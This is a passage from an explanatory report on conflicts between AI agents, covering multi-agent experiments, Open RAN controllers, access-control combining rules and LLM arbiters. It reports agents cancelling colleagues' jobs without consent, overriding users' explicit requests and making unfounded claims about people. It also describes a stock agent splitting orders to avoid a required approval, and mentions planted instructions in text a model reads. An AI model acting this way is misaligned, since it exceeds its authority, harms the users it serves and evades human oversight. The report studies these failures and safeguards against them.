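The coordinator's lead comes partly from the design of the tests. Paliskara and colleagues chose clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could mostly solve, so that failures by teams would point to poor coordination. That is a reasonable way to study how teams fail, but the size of the gap is a poor forecast for an ordinary clinic. The models also ran with different reasoning settings, so a ranking of the companies' models would be unreliable.

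Splitting work between agents can worsen results even when no interests conflict. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on reasoning, coding and tool-use problems, using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. At most one design beat the single agent on average, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a similar result on reasoning tests when the single agent and the team had the same computing budget, though teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted. By contrast, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams with a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent.

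Part of the gap in *Worse Together* could therefore be the ordinary overhead of passing information between agents. These tests are also of little use in judging the economic argument for separate agents, which depends on gathering evidence for both sides of a decision.

### Cancelling a colleague's jobs

The token budget's rules let any agent cancel any job, and the system logged who cancelled it. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without agreement or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

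Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense on a night like Nadia's, when someone has to stop nearly two thirds of the work and the agents responsible may be doing nothing. The difference in scores doesn't prove that the cancellations helped, because a run with cancellations also has at least one active agent.

The group score is a sum, so it can rise even when one user is treated badly. Viktor's last five runs need 27 million tokens, as much as 15 of Nadia's jobs. Before weighting for priority, his runs score 1.85 points in total and her 15 jobs score 6. With equal weights, an agent that cancels Viktor's runs so that Nadia's jobs can finish raises the group's total by 4.15 points, but Viktor loses the 1.85 points from his runs.

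The agent that cancels the jobs doesn't know their value either. If Viktor's paper needs a complete table of ten results, having only five may be almost useless to him, and he is the person most likely to know that. If Nadia's agent messaged before cancelling, Viktor's agent could explain this. Even a message afterwards would let Viktor warn his co-authors that evening. A manager might still choose Nadia's jobs over his, but nobody had authorised Nadia's agent to make that decision.

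Agents also overrode each other in the shared orders and bookings. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks for two plain gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues can spend more of the $92 budget. An agent that ordered him an expensive gluten-free main course would be overriding him, even if the choice seemed kind. Depending on the model, between 65 and 77 per cent of team runs included at least one edit that went against the user's request. One run with Sonnet 5 included 519 such edits. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made unfounded claims about people. The finding about higher scores doesn't extend to these orders and bookings, and Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that the overrides caused the failures.

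### Adding a team lead

For the token budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others. In some versions, only the lead could change jobs. In others, it only gave advice. With both Claude models, every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead explicitly told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator at 4 and 8 users, but not at 16.

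Having a lead helped more here than in Anthropic's game-building experiment, where naming a chief executive made little difference. One likely reason is that the users here told their agents to go along with the lead. Every lead was also told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. The coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, so clearer instructions may explain some of the lead's advantage over it. The Sonnet 5 figures are also shaky, because service errors removed more than half of the four-user runs in eight of the ten versions.

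In the merge queue, a lead given no guidance made things worse. The table shows the hardest scenario, which had one test machine and 105 minutes to run tests that needed 130 minutes.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with an unguided lead | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the last fix in the order stands down | 83% | 95% |
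| Lead and team that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |

Time may be part of the reason. A test takes 12 to 45 minutes, so waiting for a lead's decision can use up much of the time available, whereas 15 minutes of planning is a small part of a 15-hour night. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't vary the deadline.

Letting only a lead confirm the purchase had no clear effect on the shared orders and bookings. When the researchers reran failed team runs with a lead, the new runs honoured the request in 47 per cent of cases with Opus 5 and 29 per cent with Sonnet 5. When they reran them with no change, the figures were 46 and 30 per cent.

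### Stating the priorities

Knowing the priority order helped both models in the hardest merge-queue scenario, but Sonnet 5's agents did much better when they also had a rule about which fix to drop. Each of these versions had only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little. The order also nearly gave the agents the answer, since dropping the last fix on the list produced the best possible plan. The test shows that agents can follow a good priority order, but a company would still have to produce one.

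The results were less consistent when the agents had to work out the order from general principles. The researchers gave them a written charter with instructions to treat the four fixes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing. In the hardest scenario, the charter raised Opus 5's teams from 65 to 81 per cent, but Sonnet 5's only from 55 to 58.

The clinic's agents improved most when their instructions required them to look for a routine appointment to move before settling for advice, a waiting list or a later date for an urgent patient. Together with instructions to act on what relatives said and to book before ending the call, this raised the success rate from 71 to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have the new instructions.

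### Reading messages before acting

The shared orders and bookings often failed because of timing. When a team placed an order, the user's special request had been sent to the agent that placed it in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. But the request had reached the text the agent was working from before it confirmed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The system delivered messages between turns, so an agent could pay while a message was still waiting.

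The researchers therefore made the software refuse to confirm an order while the agent had unread messages. When they repeated the runs that had failed before, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of them with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5. Rerunning them without the change gave rates 28 and 32 points lower, respectively.

Written rules did less to stop agents from overriding each other. The researchers gave the teams house rules, including one against changing another person's items before hearing from that person's agent. On fresh runs, the share of requests honoured rose from 44 to 58 per cent with Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 per cent with Sonnet 5. But when agents still overrode other people's items, more than 90 per cent of those edits came before they had heard from the other person's agent.

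Requiring agents to read messages was tried only on these orders and bookings, and it may not help everywhere. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81 per cent of urgent patients when they couldn't exchange messages and about 70 per cent when they could, though the silent agents could still read shared patient notes. A rule about reading messages also wouldn't help much with the token budget if most agents never act.

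### When one agent serves several users

If a coordinator does better than a team, a company could give its employees one shared agent. In *Org-Agent*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such agents with a system that breaks users' requests into small tasks, works out which ones depend on others, and carries them out in the order those dependencies require. For example, if an action needs a senior person's approval, the system gets the approval first.

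They tested *Org-Agent* partly on MUSES-Bench, which Yang and colleagues had introduced in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one task, the agent receives instructions from 2 to 20 users and has to choose which to accept, based on a common objective and the users' ranks. In another, it arranges a meeting for up to ten people, who might not reveal all their free times at first. *Org-Agent* raised success at scheduling meetings from 37 to 60 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 36 to 52 per cent with Qwen3-32B. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose only from 76 to 79 per cent.

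A single agent also gets worse as the number of users grows. GPT-4o-mini's success at scheduling meetings fell by 4.6 points per extra user without *Org-Agent* and by 1.7 points with it. Zhuang and colleagues tested group size only with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so these rates may not apply to the models in *Worse Together*, or even to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

MUSES-Bench also leaves out much of the difficulty of Nadia's night, because it gives the agent the order of authority. Zhuang and colleagues didn't compare a shared agent with a team of separate ones, so their results don't show which arrangement is better.

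A shared agent holds everyone's information and may give some of it to the wrong person, a risk that the token-budget score doesn't measure. With Qwen3-32B, the share of unauthorised users from whom the agent protected information fell from 64 to 47 per cent when Zhuang and colleagues added their system. With the other two models, it rose slightly. A company that merges its employees' agents to avoid conflicts over a budget might make it easier for, say, payroll information to reach other employees.

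### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users were unusually frank. Omar described his own jobs as routine, and Rosa volunteered that hers could wait until Friday. If employees learn that urgent-sounding requests get the tokens, they have good reason to call everything urgent. A lead that ranks jobs by value would then be relying on exaggerated claims, as would a coordinator. The simulation did not test team leads or stated priorities against users who were trying to game them.

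Simulated users also start each run with no memory of the last, so Viktor can't complain to his manager or tell his agent to cancel Nadia's jobs first next time. Repeated interference could start a feud that lowers later scores, even if each cancellation raises the score that night. Repetition could also help, because someone who gives way on Monday can ask for priority on Tuesday.

Nadia's replies were scripted, and the users ordering dinner told their agents not to wait for them. Real colleagues would sometimes settle the matter themselves in a two-minute conversation, so the tests are probably harsher than an ordinary working day. But they fairly represent conditions when everyone has gone home and left the agents running overnight.

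## Compromise between control programs in mobile networks

A stated priority order helped employees' agents share a test queue, but someone had to write it first. Mobile phone operators have dealt with conflicts between programs for longer than most companies. An operator runs separate programs for energy saving, load balancing and service quality on the same radio equipment, and each can spoil the others' results. Mobile standards have covered coordination between such programs since Release 10, in about 2011, according to Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*.

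The programs that researchers have tested are automated controllers, not language-model agents, and nearly all the tests are simulations.

### Programs from different suppliers

A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator, mainly antennas and the computers that control them. A single supplier used to provide the whole network and deal with conflicts between its programs. Open RAN is a newer design with standard connections between the parts, so an operator can buy the parts from different companies. Control programs from several suppliers then run on one shared controller. Engineers call the programs that act within about a second "xApps".

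*QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) describes four common control programs in mobile networks. One saves energy, another spreads phones evenly between cells (the areas that individual antennas serve), a third improves coverage and capacity, and the last keeps calls connected when phones move between cells. All four can change a cell's transmit power. The paper cites earlier research in which data speeds fell by about half when an energy-saving program and a speed-maximising program ran together.

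An operator could avoid some of these conflicts by buying one program that does everything, but then it would depend on one supplier again. It could also have the programs share their data and learn to cooperate, but suppliers may refuse, and sharing data takes too long for a fast controller. Much of the engineering work is therefore on settling conflicts between programs that the operator can't inspect or modify.

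### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, an association of operators, suppliers and researchers, writes the specifications for Open RAN. It distinguishes three types of conflict, which *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) summarises. Suppose the energy-saving program switches off cell 7 at two in the morning because few phones are using it.

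In a direct conflict, two programs try to control the same setting. For example, the coverage program orders cell 7 to stay on while another program orders it to switch off.

In an indirect conflict, the programs change different settings that affect the same part of the network's operation. For example, the load-balancing program moves a group of phones into cell 8, and then another program shuts down cell 7 next door. Cell 7's phones also move to cell 8 and overload it. The operator could have foreseen this, because it knows that both settings affect the load on cell 8.

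In an implicit conflict, programs with different goals interfere with each other in a way that isn't obvious. For example, phones in an office block near cell 7 switch to a distant cell, and video calls that a service-quality program manages begin to break up. Nothing in the operator's records links cell 7 to those calls.

Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what the operator knows. As Wadud and colleagues point out, the same conflict becomes indirect once the operator records the link between cell 7 and the video calls. This may be why sources classify similar cases differently. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), for example, treats a clash between energy saving and load balancing as implicit.

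Some of these clashes are only miscoordination. *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024) describes an energy-saving program that issues a "FORBID" policy for each cell it decides to switch off, so that the program steering phones between cells stops sending phones there. It deletes the policy when the cell comes back on. The policy doesn't help if the two programs' objectives conflict over whether the cell should be off.

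### Tracing harm back to a change

An operator can find direct conflicts before anything goes wrong by comparing the lists of settings that its programs control. For the other types it needs to notice harm and work backwards. The detection system that Wadud and colleagues use in their research relies on a few records:

1. The controller logs every change, with the program that requested it, the setting, the cell and the time.
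2. A map lists which settings affect each performance measure and which program is responsible for that measure.
3. A monitor compares each measure with the operator's limit and logs the time of any breach.

In the example, cell 7 is switched off at 2.00, and at 2.01 the share of dropped calls in cell 8 rises above its limit. The system looks up the settings known to affect dropped calls in cell 8. The list includes the state of cell 7, which the log shows the energy-saving program has just changed. The system therefore reports an indirect conflict between that program and the one that manages dropped calls. If the state of cell 7 weren't on the list, the system could report only a suspected implicit conflict.

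The timing suggests that the energy-saving program did the damage but doesn't prove it. The cause might instead have been a late train full of passengers arriving at 2.01. The operator can check whether the calls drop on other nights when cell 7 goes off, or switch the cell back on and see whether they recover. The system will also miss any harm that the operator doesn't measure or that stays just inside a limit.

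*PACIFISTA* (2024) tries to catch conflicts earlier. It runs each program in a test environment, builds a statistical profile of its behaviour and uses the profiles to estimate how badly a set of programs would clash. The operator's policy then determines which programs may run together. This is a sensible precaution, but it may exclude a program the operator needs, even when a different transmit power might have let both conflicting programs run. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange. Most of these programs aren't open source, and *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* warns that even a network running several of them may not produce the rarer types of conflict for researchers to study.

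### Three ways to choose a setting

Once the operator has found a conflict, it has to choose a setting. Suppose cell 7 could be off (A), on at low power (B) or on at full power (C). A utility is a score, here from 0 to 1, for how well an option serves a program's objective. The figures are invented.

| Option | Energy-saving program | Service-quality program | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
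| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

The operator chooses A if it gives the energy-saving program strict priority, C if it adds the two utilities with equal weights, and B if it multiplies them. The scores are the same in each case, so choosing a method sets a priority, whether or not the operator intends it. The coding agent similarly proposed a speed contest because Rust would probably win it.

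The general form of the sum is

w × first utility + (1 − w) × second utility,

where w is the weight on the first program. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It favours balanced options because a score near zero for either program drags the whole product towards zero.

No choice of w makes the sum select B. It selects A when the weight on energy saving is above about 0.54, and C when the weight is below that. B is never selected because the operator could do at least as well by using A on half the nights and C on the other half. The average utilities would then be 0.6 and 0.55, which is slightly better than B for service and no worse for energy. People who live near cell 7 might still object to alternating, since they would lose their signal every other night.

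The sum also depends on the scale of each score. If the supplier of the service-quality program halved all the utilities it reported, the sums would be 1.0, 0.85 and 0.75, and the operator would switch from C to A. The products would all halve, so B would still come first. This is an advantage when two scores measure things as different as watts and video quality.

The product also has a weakness, because the option it favours can depend on where zero is set. Nash's theory multiplies each side's gains over what it would get without an agreement. If the service-quality program would get 0.15 without one, its gain would be 0.35 under B and 0.75 under C. The products would then be 0.21 for B and 0.225 for C, so C would be chosen. The operator therefore also has to decide what happens when the programs can't agree.

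### QACM in a simulated network

QACM, short for "QoS-aware conflict mitigation", starts from a minimum acceptable result for each program. For every possible setting, it calculates how far each program would fall short of its minimum, multiplies each shortfall by the program's weight and adds them up. It then multiplies that total by 1,000, subtracts the square of the number of programs that reach their minimum, and chooses the setting with the lowest score. Exceeding a minimum does not improve the score further.

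If the energy-saving program's minimum is 0.5 and the service-quality program's is 0.45, B satisfies both, so QACM chooses it. If the operator raises the service minimum to 0.8, no option satisfies both. With equal weights, the results are 299 for A, 149 for B and 99 for C, so QACM chooses C. The minimums also set a priority, but they may be easier for a manager to discuss than weights because they define what each program has to deliver.

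Wadud and colleagues tested QACM in a ten-minute simulation with two base stations and ten moving devices. The coverage program had set the transmit power to 40 dBm (10 watts), and the energy-saving program then cut it to 6 dBm (about 0.004 watts). They compared QACM with methods that choose the highest product and the highest weighted sum.

| Method | Power chosen | Energy use against its limit | Data speed against its minimum |
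|---|---|---|---|
| Highest product, equal weights | 6 dBm | 142% below | 39% below |
| QACM, equal weights | 15 dBm | on the limit | 3% below |
| Highest weighted sum, 0.9 on coverage | 40 dBm | 256% above | 200% above |
| QACM, 0.9 on coverage | 16 dBm | 5% above | 3% above |

QACM came much closer to both targets, although with equal weights it still missed one. This is unsurprising, because QACM is designed to meet targets and neither baseline uses them.

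Energy use can't fall 142 per cent below a limit, because at 100 per cent below it would be zero. The percentages presumably refer to the paper's converted scores rather than to watt-hours or megabits, so "3 per cent below" probably doesn't mean that customers got speeds 3 per cent too low.

The conversion to z-scores may also have handicapped the baseline that picks the setting with the highest product of the programs' scores. A z-score is a result's distance from the average in standard deviations, so any result below average is negative. Two negative scores have a positive product, so a setting that is bad for both programs can look like a good compromise. In one of the paper's three-program examples, the setting with the highest product met only one program's minimum, possibly because two negative scores and one positive score also have a positive product. Wadud and colleagues don't describe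 a correction for this.

QACM also relies on each program to predict its own results at every setting. The researchers ran the simulation without the shared controller and wrote the programs themselves, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate these predictions. A supplier whose product keeps losing these contests might have a reason to exaggerate them.

### Whether to intervene at all

Conflicts in a network can disappear within seconds, so later researchers have studied whether the operator should step in. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with the coverage and energy-saving programs again making opposite requests about transmit power. Their method predicts the signal strength half a second ahead and uses past errors to put a margin of 3.36 decibels around the prediction. If the signal would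 be strong enough even at the bottom of that range, the method allows both requests. If it would be too weak even at the top, the method blocks or shrinks the power cut. Otherwise, it delays the cut and checks again, at most twice.

Leaving the conflict alone was bad for both programs. Average data speed was 68.4 megabits per second without intervention, 76.8 when the coverage program always had priority and 80.2 with the new method. Energy use was also highest without intervention, and the new method reduced it by 2.6 per cent. The signal was below the operator's minimum at 93 per cent of decisions without intervention, 79 per cent with fixed priority and 58 per cent with the new method, which is still poor. Oddly, always favouring the coverage program produced worse coverage than a method that sometimes allows power reductions, and the paper does little to explain this.

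Wadud and colleagues report 30 per cent fewer interventions with a new method than with fixed priority, based on one run with 400 conflicts. Fixed priority overrode a request in all 400. The new method did so in 280, but it delayed requests in another 101. If a delay counts as an intervention, the reduction is under 5 per cent.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, a companion study by Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), simulated a system that intervenes only when the likely benefit clearly exceeds the cost. This selective system gained 0.132 units of utility per intervention, 3.9 times as much as a system that always intervenes. But it intervened only 23 times per run on average, compared with 118. Multiplying these figures gives a total gain of about 3.1 units per run for the selective system and about 4.0 for the one that always intervenes. A simpler rule,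 to act whenever the expected gain is positive, would have gained about 5.5. The selective system therefore looks best only to an operator that values gain per intervention over total gain. The units come from the researchers' own model of loss, which they call "not a physical law".

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested one conflict-resolution scheme on real radio equipment, transmitting over the air in a purpose-built test centre. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* describes this as the first assessment of its kind. The scheme reduced the variability of download speeds by 78 per cent. The result shows that conflict detection and resolution can work outside a simulator, though steadier speeds aren't necessarily faster and the test centre did not serve paying customers.

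### A draft on conflicts between network agents

Janz and colleagues extend these ideas to AI agents that manage networks. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The first version is dated 10 June 2026 and expires on 12 December. Janz and colleagues presented the paper for discussion to a research group in Vienna in 2026, with slides titled *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*. The paper contains no experiments, and the IETF hasn't adopted or endorsed it.

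The draft lists five sources of conflict.

| Source of conflict | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Demands that can't both hold | One caps a cell's speed below 5 megabits per second, another requires more than 8 | Refuse one, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule |
| Demands that pull against each other | A minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost | Balance utilities, negotiate or set a price |
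| Order of actions | Two agents change one device, and the result depends on which goes first | Put the actions in sequence |
| Downstream effects | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature cancels the benefit | Rehearse the actions in a simulation, then check the results |
| Standing rules | An agent's plan meets a manual setting or a built-in policy | Give the rule precedence, or restate it as a goal |

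It lists ten types of method for resolving conflicts: a ruling by a coordinator, markets in which agents bid, negotiation, formal argument, voting, joint optimisation, learned cooperation, weighted utilities, fixed rules and testing on a simulated copy of the network. Janz and colleagues warn that the aggregation rule behind weighted utilities "silently bakes in operational choices", which is the problem with options A, B and C.

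They think it matters more whether a conflict is visible in advance than which source it comes from. Anyone who compares the two speed limits in the table will see the contradiction. In their own longer example, an operator raises the capacity of one service, and four control loops respond. The radio loop takes capacity from a neighbouring service within a fraction of a second. The loop that reroutes traffic needs seconds or minutes to catch up, and meanwhile another loop is already admitting extra users. The neighbouring service slows down, although each loop has done its job correctly. Comparing instructions would have exposed the clash between the three coding agents, but it wouldn't have helped here because the problem lay in the timing.

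The draft therefore recommends combining methods. Fixed rules first remove any action that is unsafe or outside an agent's authority. A method suited to the type of conflict then chooses among the remaining actions, and a simulation tests the choice. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to the last settings that worked and alerts a person. This advice is reasonable, but the whole system could be expensive to build, and the draft doesn't estimate the cost.

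Janz and colleagues also criticise a separate IETF draft that defines how AI agents in networks should talk to each other but barely covers what happens when two of them conflict. They propose placing each agent inside the part of the system that already has authority over the equipment. The European standards body ETSI has taken the same position, but Janz and colleagues contribute to its work, so this agreement isn't independent support.

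### What carries over to customer decisions

Record-keeping is the easiest part of the mobile-network approach to apply to the shop. The loop of holds and goodwill credits between the shop's two agents is an indirect conflict as the term is used in mobile networks. If a log showed that a credit followed one of the fraud agent's own holds, the agent could ignore that credit. The shop would also need a map of which actions affect which measures, and it could start with the few actions that affect both agents' scores.

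A network controller detects within half a second whether the signal has dropped, and it can reverse a bad change before most people notice. Harm to customers takes longer to notice, and a shop that refuses an honest customer may never find out that it made a mistake.

Compromise works less well for some decisions than for transmit power, which has many useful values between high and low. A refund claim is normally either owed or not. Suppose the service agent scores 1 if the shop pays a $120 claim in full and 0 if it refuses, the fraud agent scores the reverse, and both score 0.5 if the shop pays $60. The product of their scores is 0 for full payment or refusal and 0.25 for half payment, so the Nash method selects half payment. An honest customer then loses $60 that the shop owes, or a fraudster gains $60. If the harm of each mistake shrinks in proportion, a half payment at a 40 per cent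 chance of fraud costs the shop $78 on average, compared with $48 for paying in full. The half payment is fair to the two agents, but the customer isn't a party to the bargain.

The utilities are also harder to agree on in a company. A network operator can measure energy and data speed, even if it has to decide how much each matters. A company can't directly measure the harm to an honest customer who waits a week for money, and the departments that supply the scores have an interest in the result. Halving one program's scores changed the operator's choice from C to A, so a dispute in a company over how to scale the scores is in effect a dispute over whose preferred option is chosen.

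A company should remove unlawful options before it compares the rest, as the Internet-Draft proposes for unsafe actions. If option C broke the law and the company only deducted 0.05 for that, C would still have the highest sum, 1.15 against 1.1. A larger deduction would fix this example, but a big enough gain elsewhere could always outweigh it. A UK bank, for instance, can't trade its duty to reimburse scam victims against its fraud agent's score. Some duties are less definite, and the Consumer Duty still leaves banks some trade-offs to weigh.

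Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggested that when agents can't find an acceptable compromise, they can move the negotiation up a level and revise their goals or the way they score results. Mobile operators often can't do this with programs they buy from outside suppliers, so they settle for mediating between them. By contrast, a company that writes its own agents' instructions can penalise both agents for the two kinds of mistake in the same proportion, as in the refund example, which leaves them nothing to negotiate. If the company rents its fraud agent from a supplier that won't reveal or change the scoring, it has to settle for mediating too.

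## Vetoes, spending limits and escalation between agents

A refund claim leaves little room for compromise, so a company may prefer to fix in advance whose answer prevails. Large organisations faced a version of this problem before they had AI agents, because several departments write rules about who may do what, and those rules can contradict each other. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard from an industry body, defines several methods for turning a "permit" and a "deny" into one decision. OASIS wrote it for conventional software, but a shop could treat each agent's answer as one of the decisions to combine. (The examples and figures below are invented unless they have a named source.)

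Suppose the service agent approves a $120 refund and the fraud agent refuses it. Under deny-overrides, any refusal blocks the refund, so the shop doesn't pay. Under permit-overrides, one approval is enough, so the shop pays. Under first-applicable, the system consults the agents in a fixed order and stops at the first one that approves or refuses. If the service agent comes first, the shop pays and the system never consults the fraud agent.

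Of these methods, only first-applicable ranks the agents. Deny-overrides gives both agents a veto, so the service agent could also block a refund that the fraud agent had cleared. The method also sets the shop's threshold. In the refund example, the shop would refuse refunds above a fraud probability of 0.2 under deny-overrides and 0.9 under permit-overrides, when the right threshold was 0.6. A priority rule settles the dispute but doesn't correct either agent's threshold.

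XACML can also prevent the shop from promising a refund and then freezing it. A policy can attach an obligation to its answer, which is an action the payment system must take when it carries out the decision, such as sending a message. The payment system receives only the obligations attached to the winning answer. If the message "your refund is approved" is attached to the service agent's approval, and the fraud agent's refusal prevails, the customer never gets the message.

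OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps these methods but no longer ties them to one file format.

### When an agent fails to answer

XACML distinguishes between a claim outside an agent's remit and an agent that has crashed. In the table, the service agent approves the refund every time.

| Method | Fraud agent refuses | Claim is outside the fraud agent's remit | Fraud agent returns an error |
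|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Refuse | Pay | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| First-applicable, fraud agent first | Refuse | Pay | No decision |
| First-applicable, service agent first | Pay | Pay | Pay |

When an agent's answer is missing, a system can easily treat the claim as outside that agent's remit. Suppose the shop's refusal rule covers only claims with a fraud score above 0.6, and the score never arrives. By default, XACML counts the missing score as failing that test, so the rule doesn't apply and the shop pays, even under deny-overrides. Whoever writes the rule has to mark the score as mandatory if its absence should count as an error.

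The company can set the payment system to refuse or pay a claim when there is no decision, and the system may also ask again. Suppose 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, paying a fraudulent claim costs $120, and refusing an honest customer costs $180. Paying everyone during an outage then costs an average of $2.40 a claim, and refusing everyone costs $176.40. Paying is cheaper unless fraudsters learn of the outage and make more than 60 per cent of the claims. A bank about to send a large transfer that it can't recover has more reason to hold the money and ask again.

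Cedar, an open-source language for such rules from Amazon Web Services, resembles deny-overrides in that any "forbid" beats any "permit". But Cedar skips any rule that returns an error. If the fraud agent's rule fails, the shop pays the $120, whereas XACML's deny-overrides would have left the payment undecided. Cedar's designers worried that otherwise an application with 100 working rules might start refusing every request because of an error in the 101st. The shop's software can check the list of errors and hold the payment, but only if somebody has programmed it to. Two companies could therefore both say that their fraud agent has a veto, yet handle the same outage in opposite ways.

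### Where the rule has to sit

A veto written into the service agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as untrusted, because it can make mistakes and an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads. The model can move money only by calling a tool, so AWS puts the check at a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway blocks every call that no rule allows.

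The gateway is a live commercial product, and AWS has an interest in recommending it. *Worse Together* gives some independent support. When its agents placed shared food orders, they often broke a written house rule but couldn't get past a check in the ordering software.

In the shop, the payment system has to get the fraud check result directly from the fraud agent. If the service agent's refund request included a "fraud check passed" field instead, the service agent's model would fill it in and might get it wrong. In a similar AWS example about discounts, the customer's membership tier comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model.

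The check also has to cover every way of giving the customer money. If it covers only refunds, the service agent can bypass the fraud agent's veto by issuing a goodwill credit.

Rules at a gateway can be wrong too. In one of AWS's examples, a rule lets gold customers process refunds under $100, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition overrides the permission, so gold customers can't get any refund. AWS's software can prove mathematically that two such rules conflict and reject them before they take effect, but it can't detect that a consistent rule differs from what the manager wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but gives a sample rule that allows only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail.

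### An agent as arbiter

The shop could have an orchestrating agent read both agents' reasons and decide, instead of fixing the winner in advance. This arbiter could consider things no rule mentions, such as a strike at the courier's depot. Research on language models as judges mostly has them rate answers or assess factual claims, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would judge refund disputes.

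Letting several models discuss a judgement can help. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review, describes ChatEval, in which models with different personas debate the quality of an answer before rating it. Debate improved the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16 per cent compared with prompting a single model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests reasons why debate made ChatEval's judgements less robust. A persuasive agent may convince the others of an unfounded claim, or the group may build on whichever argument came first. The relevant facts can also get lost in the long exchange. Both findings could be right, since a panel can match human ratings well on average and still be easy to sway in a particular case.

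An arbiter should at least hear from both agents. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser made them more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was confidently wrong. Hearing two opposing debaters made them more robust, though GPT-4o's accuracy then depended partly on who spoke first.

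Other biases may matter more for refunds. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) cites evidence that model judges favour longer arguments and tend to agree with what they hear. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that a judge's prior beliefs strongly influence its decisions on subjective matters. Whether a pair of headphones is still in "unused condition" is partly subjective. In Borkakoty and colleagues' tests, a model often reached different decisions when it judged the same return twice. These models are older, and current ones may be more consistent, but a company would need to test that on its own refund claims.

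One possible safeguard is to tell the arbiter each agent's job. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), a separate model receives the debating agents' instructions and scores their reasoning on whether each agent kept to its role and supported its claims with evidence. An arbiter told that the service agent is scored on customer satisfaction could give less weight to its assurances. But a well-argued case can still be wrong, for instance if an earlier hold has made an honest customer's account look suspicious.

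The arbiter may also share the agents' weaknesses. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents that all run on variants of one model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model consistently misreads, and all five agents pass the transactions. Their agreement makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. A sixth variant acting as arbiter would probably agree with them.

The shop can easily check whether the order of the cases affects the arbiter's verdict by running it twice, once with the service agent's case first and once with the fraud agent's. If the verdict changes, the claim should go to a person. This won't catch an arbiter that is wrong both times, so the payment system should keep its own limits to stop a persuasive customer from getting $5,000 for a $120 parcel.

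### Spending limits that an agent can split

Limits fail if an agent can rearrange its requests to stay under them. The stock agent in Reid and colleagues' invented company did this when orders above $10,000 needed the chief financial officer's approval. Suppose the agent wants $45,000 of goods and the supplier offers an 8 per cent discount for a single order. If the agent places five orders of $9,000 instead, none needs approval, but the company loses the $3,600 discount.

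The limit has raised the price of the stock from $41,400 to $45,000 without reducing the amount the company buys, and the officer never saw the purchase. Lowering the limit to $5,000 would only lead to ten orders of $4,500.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an agent places a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold and nothing tracks the total. AWS doesn't name a company where this happened, so the example isn't evidence that agents commonly split orders this way.

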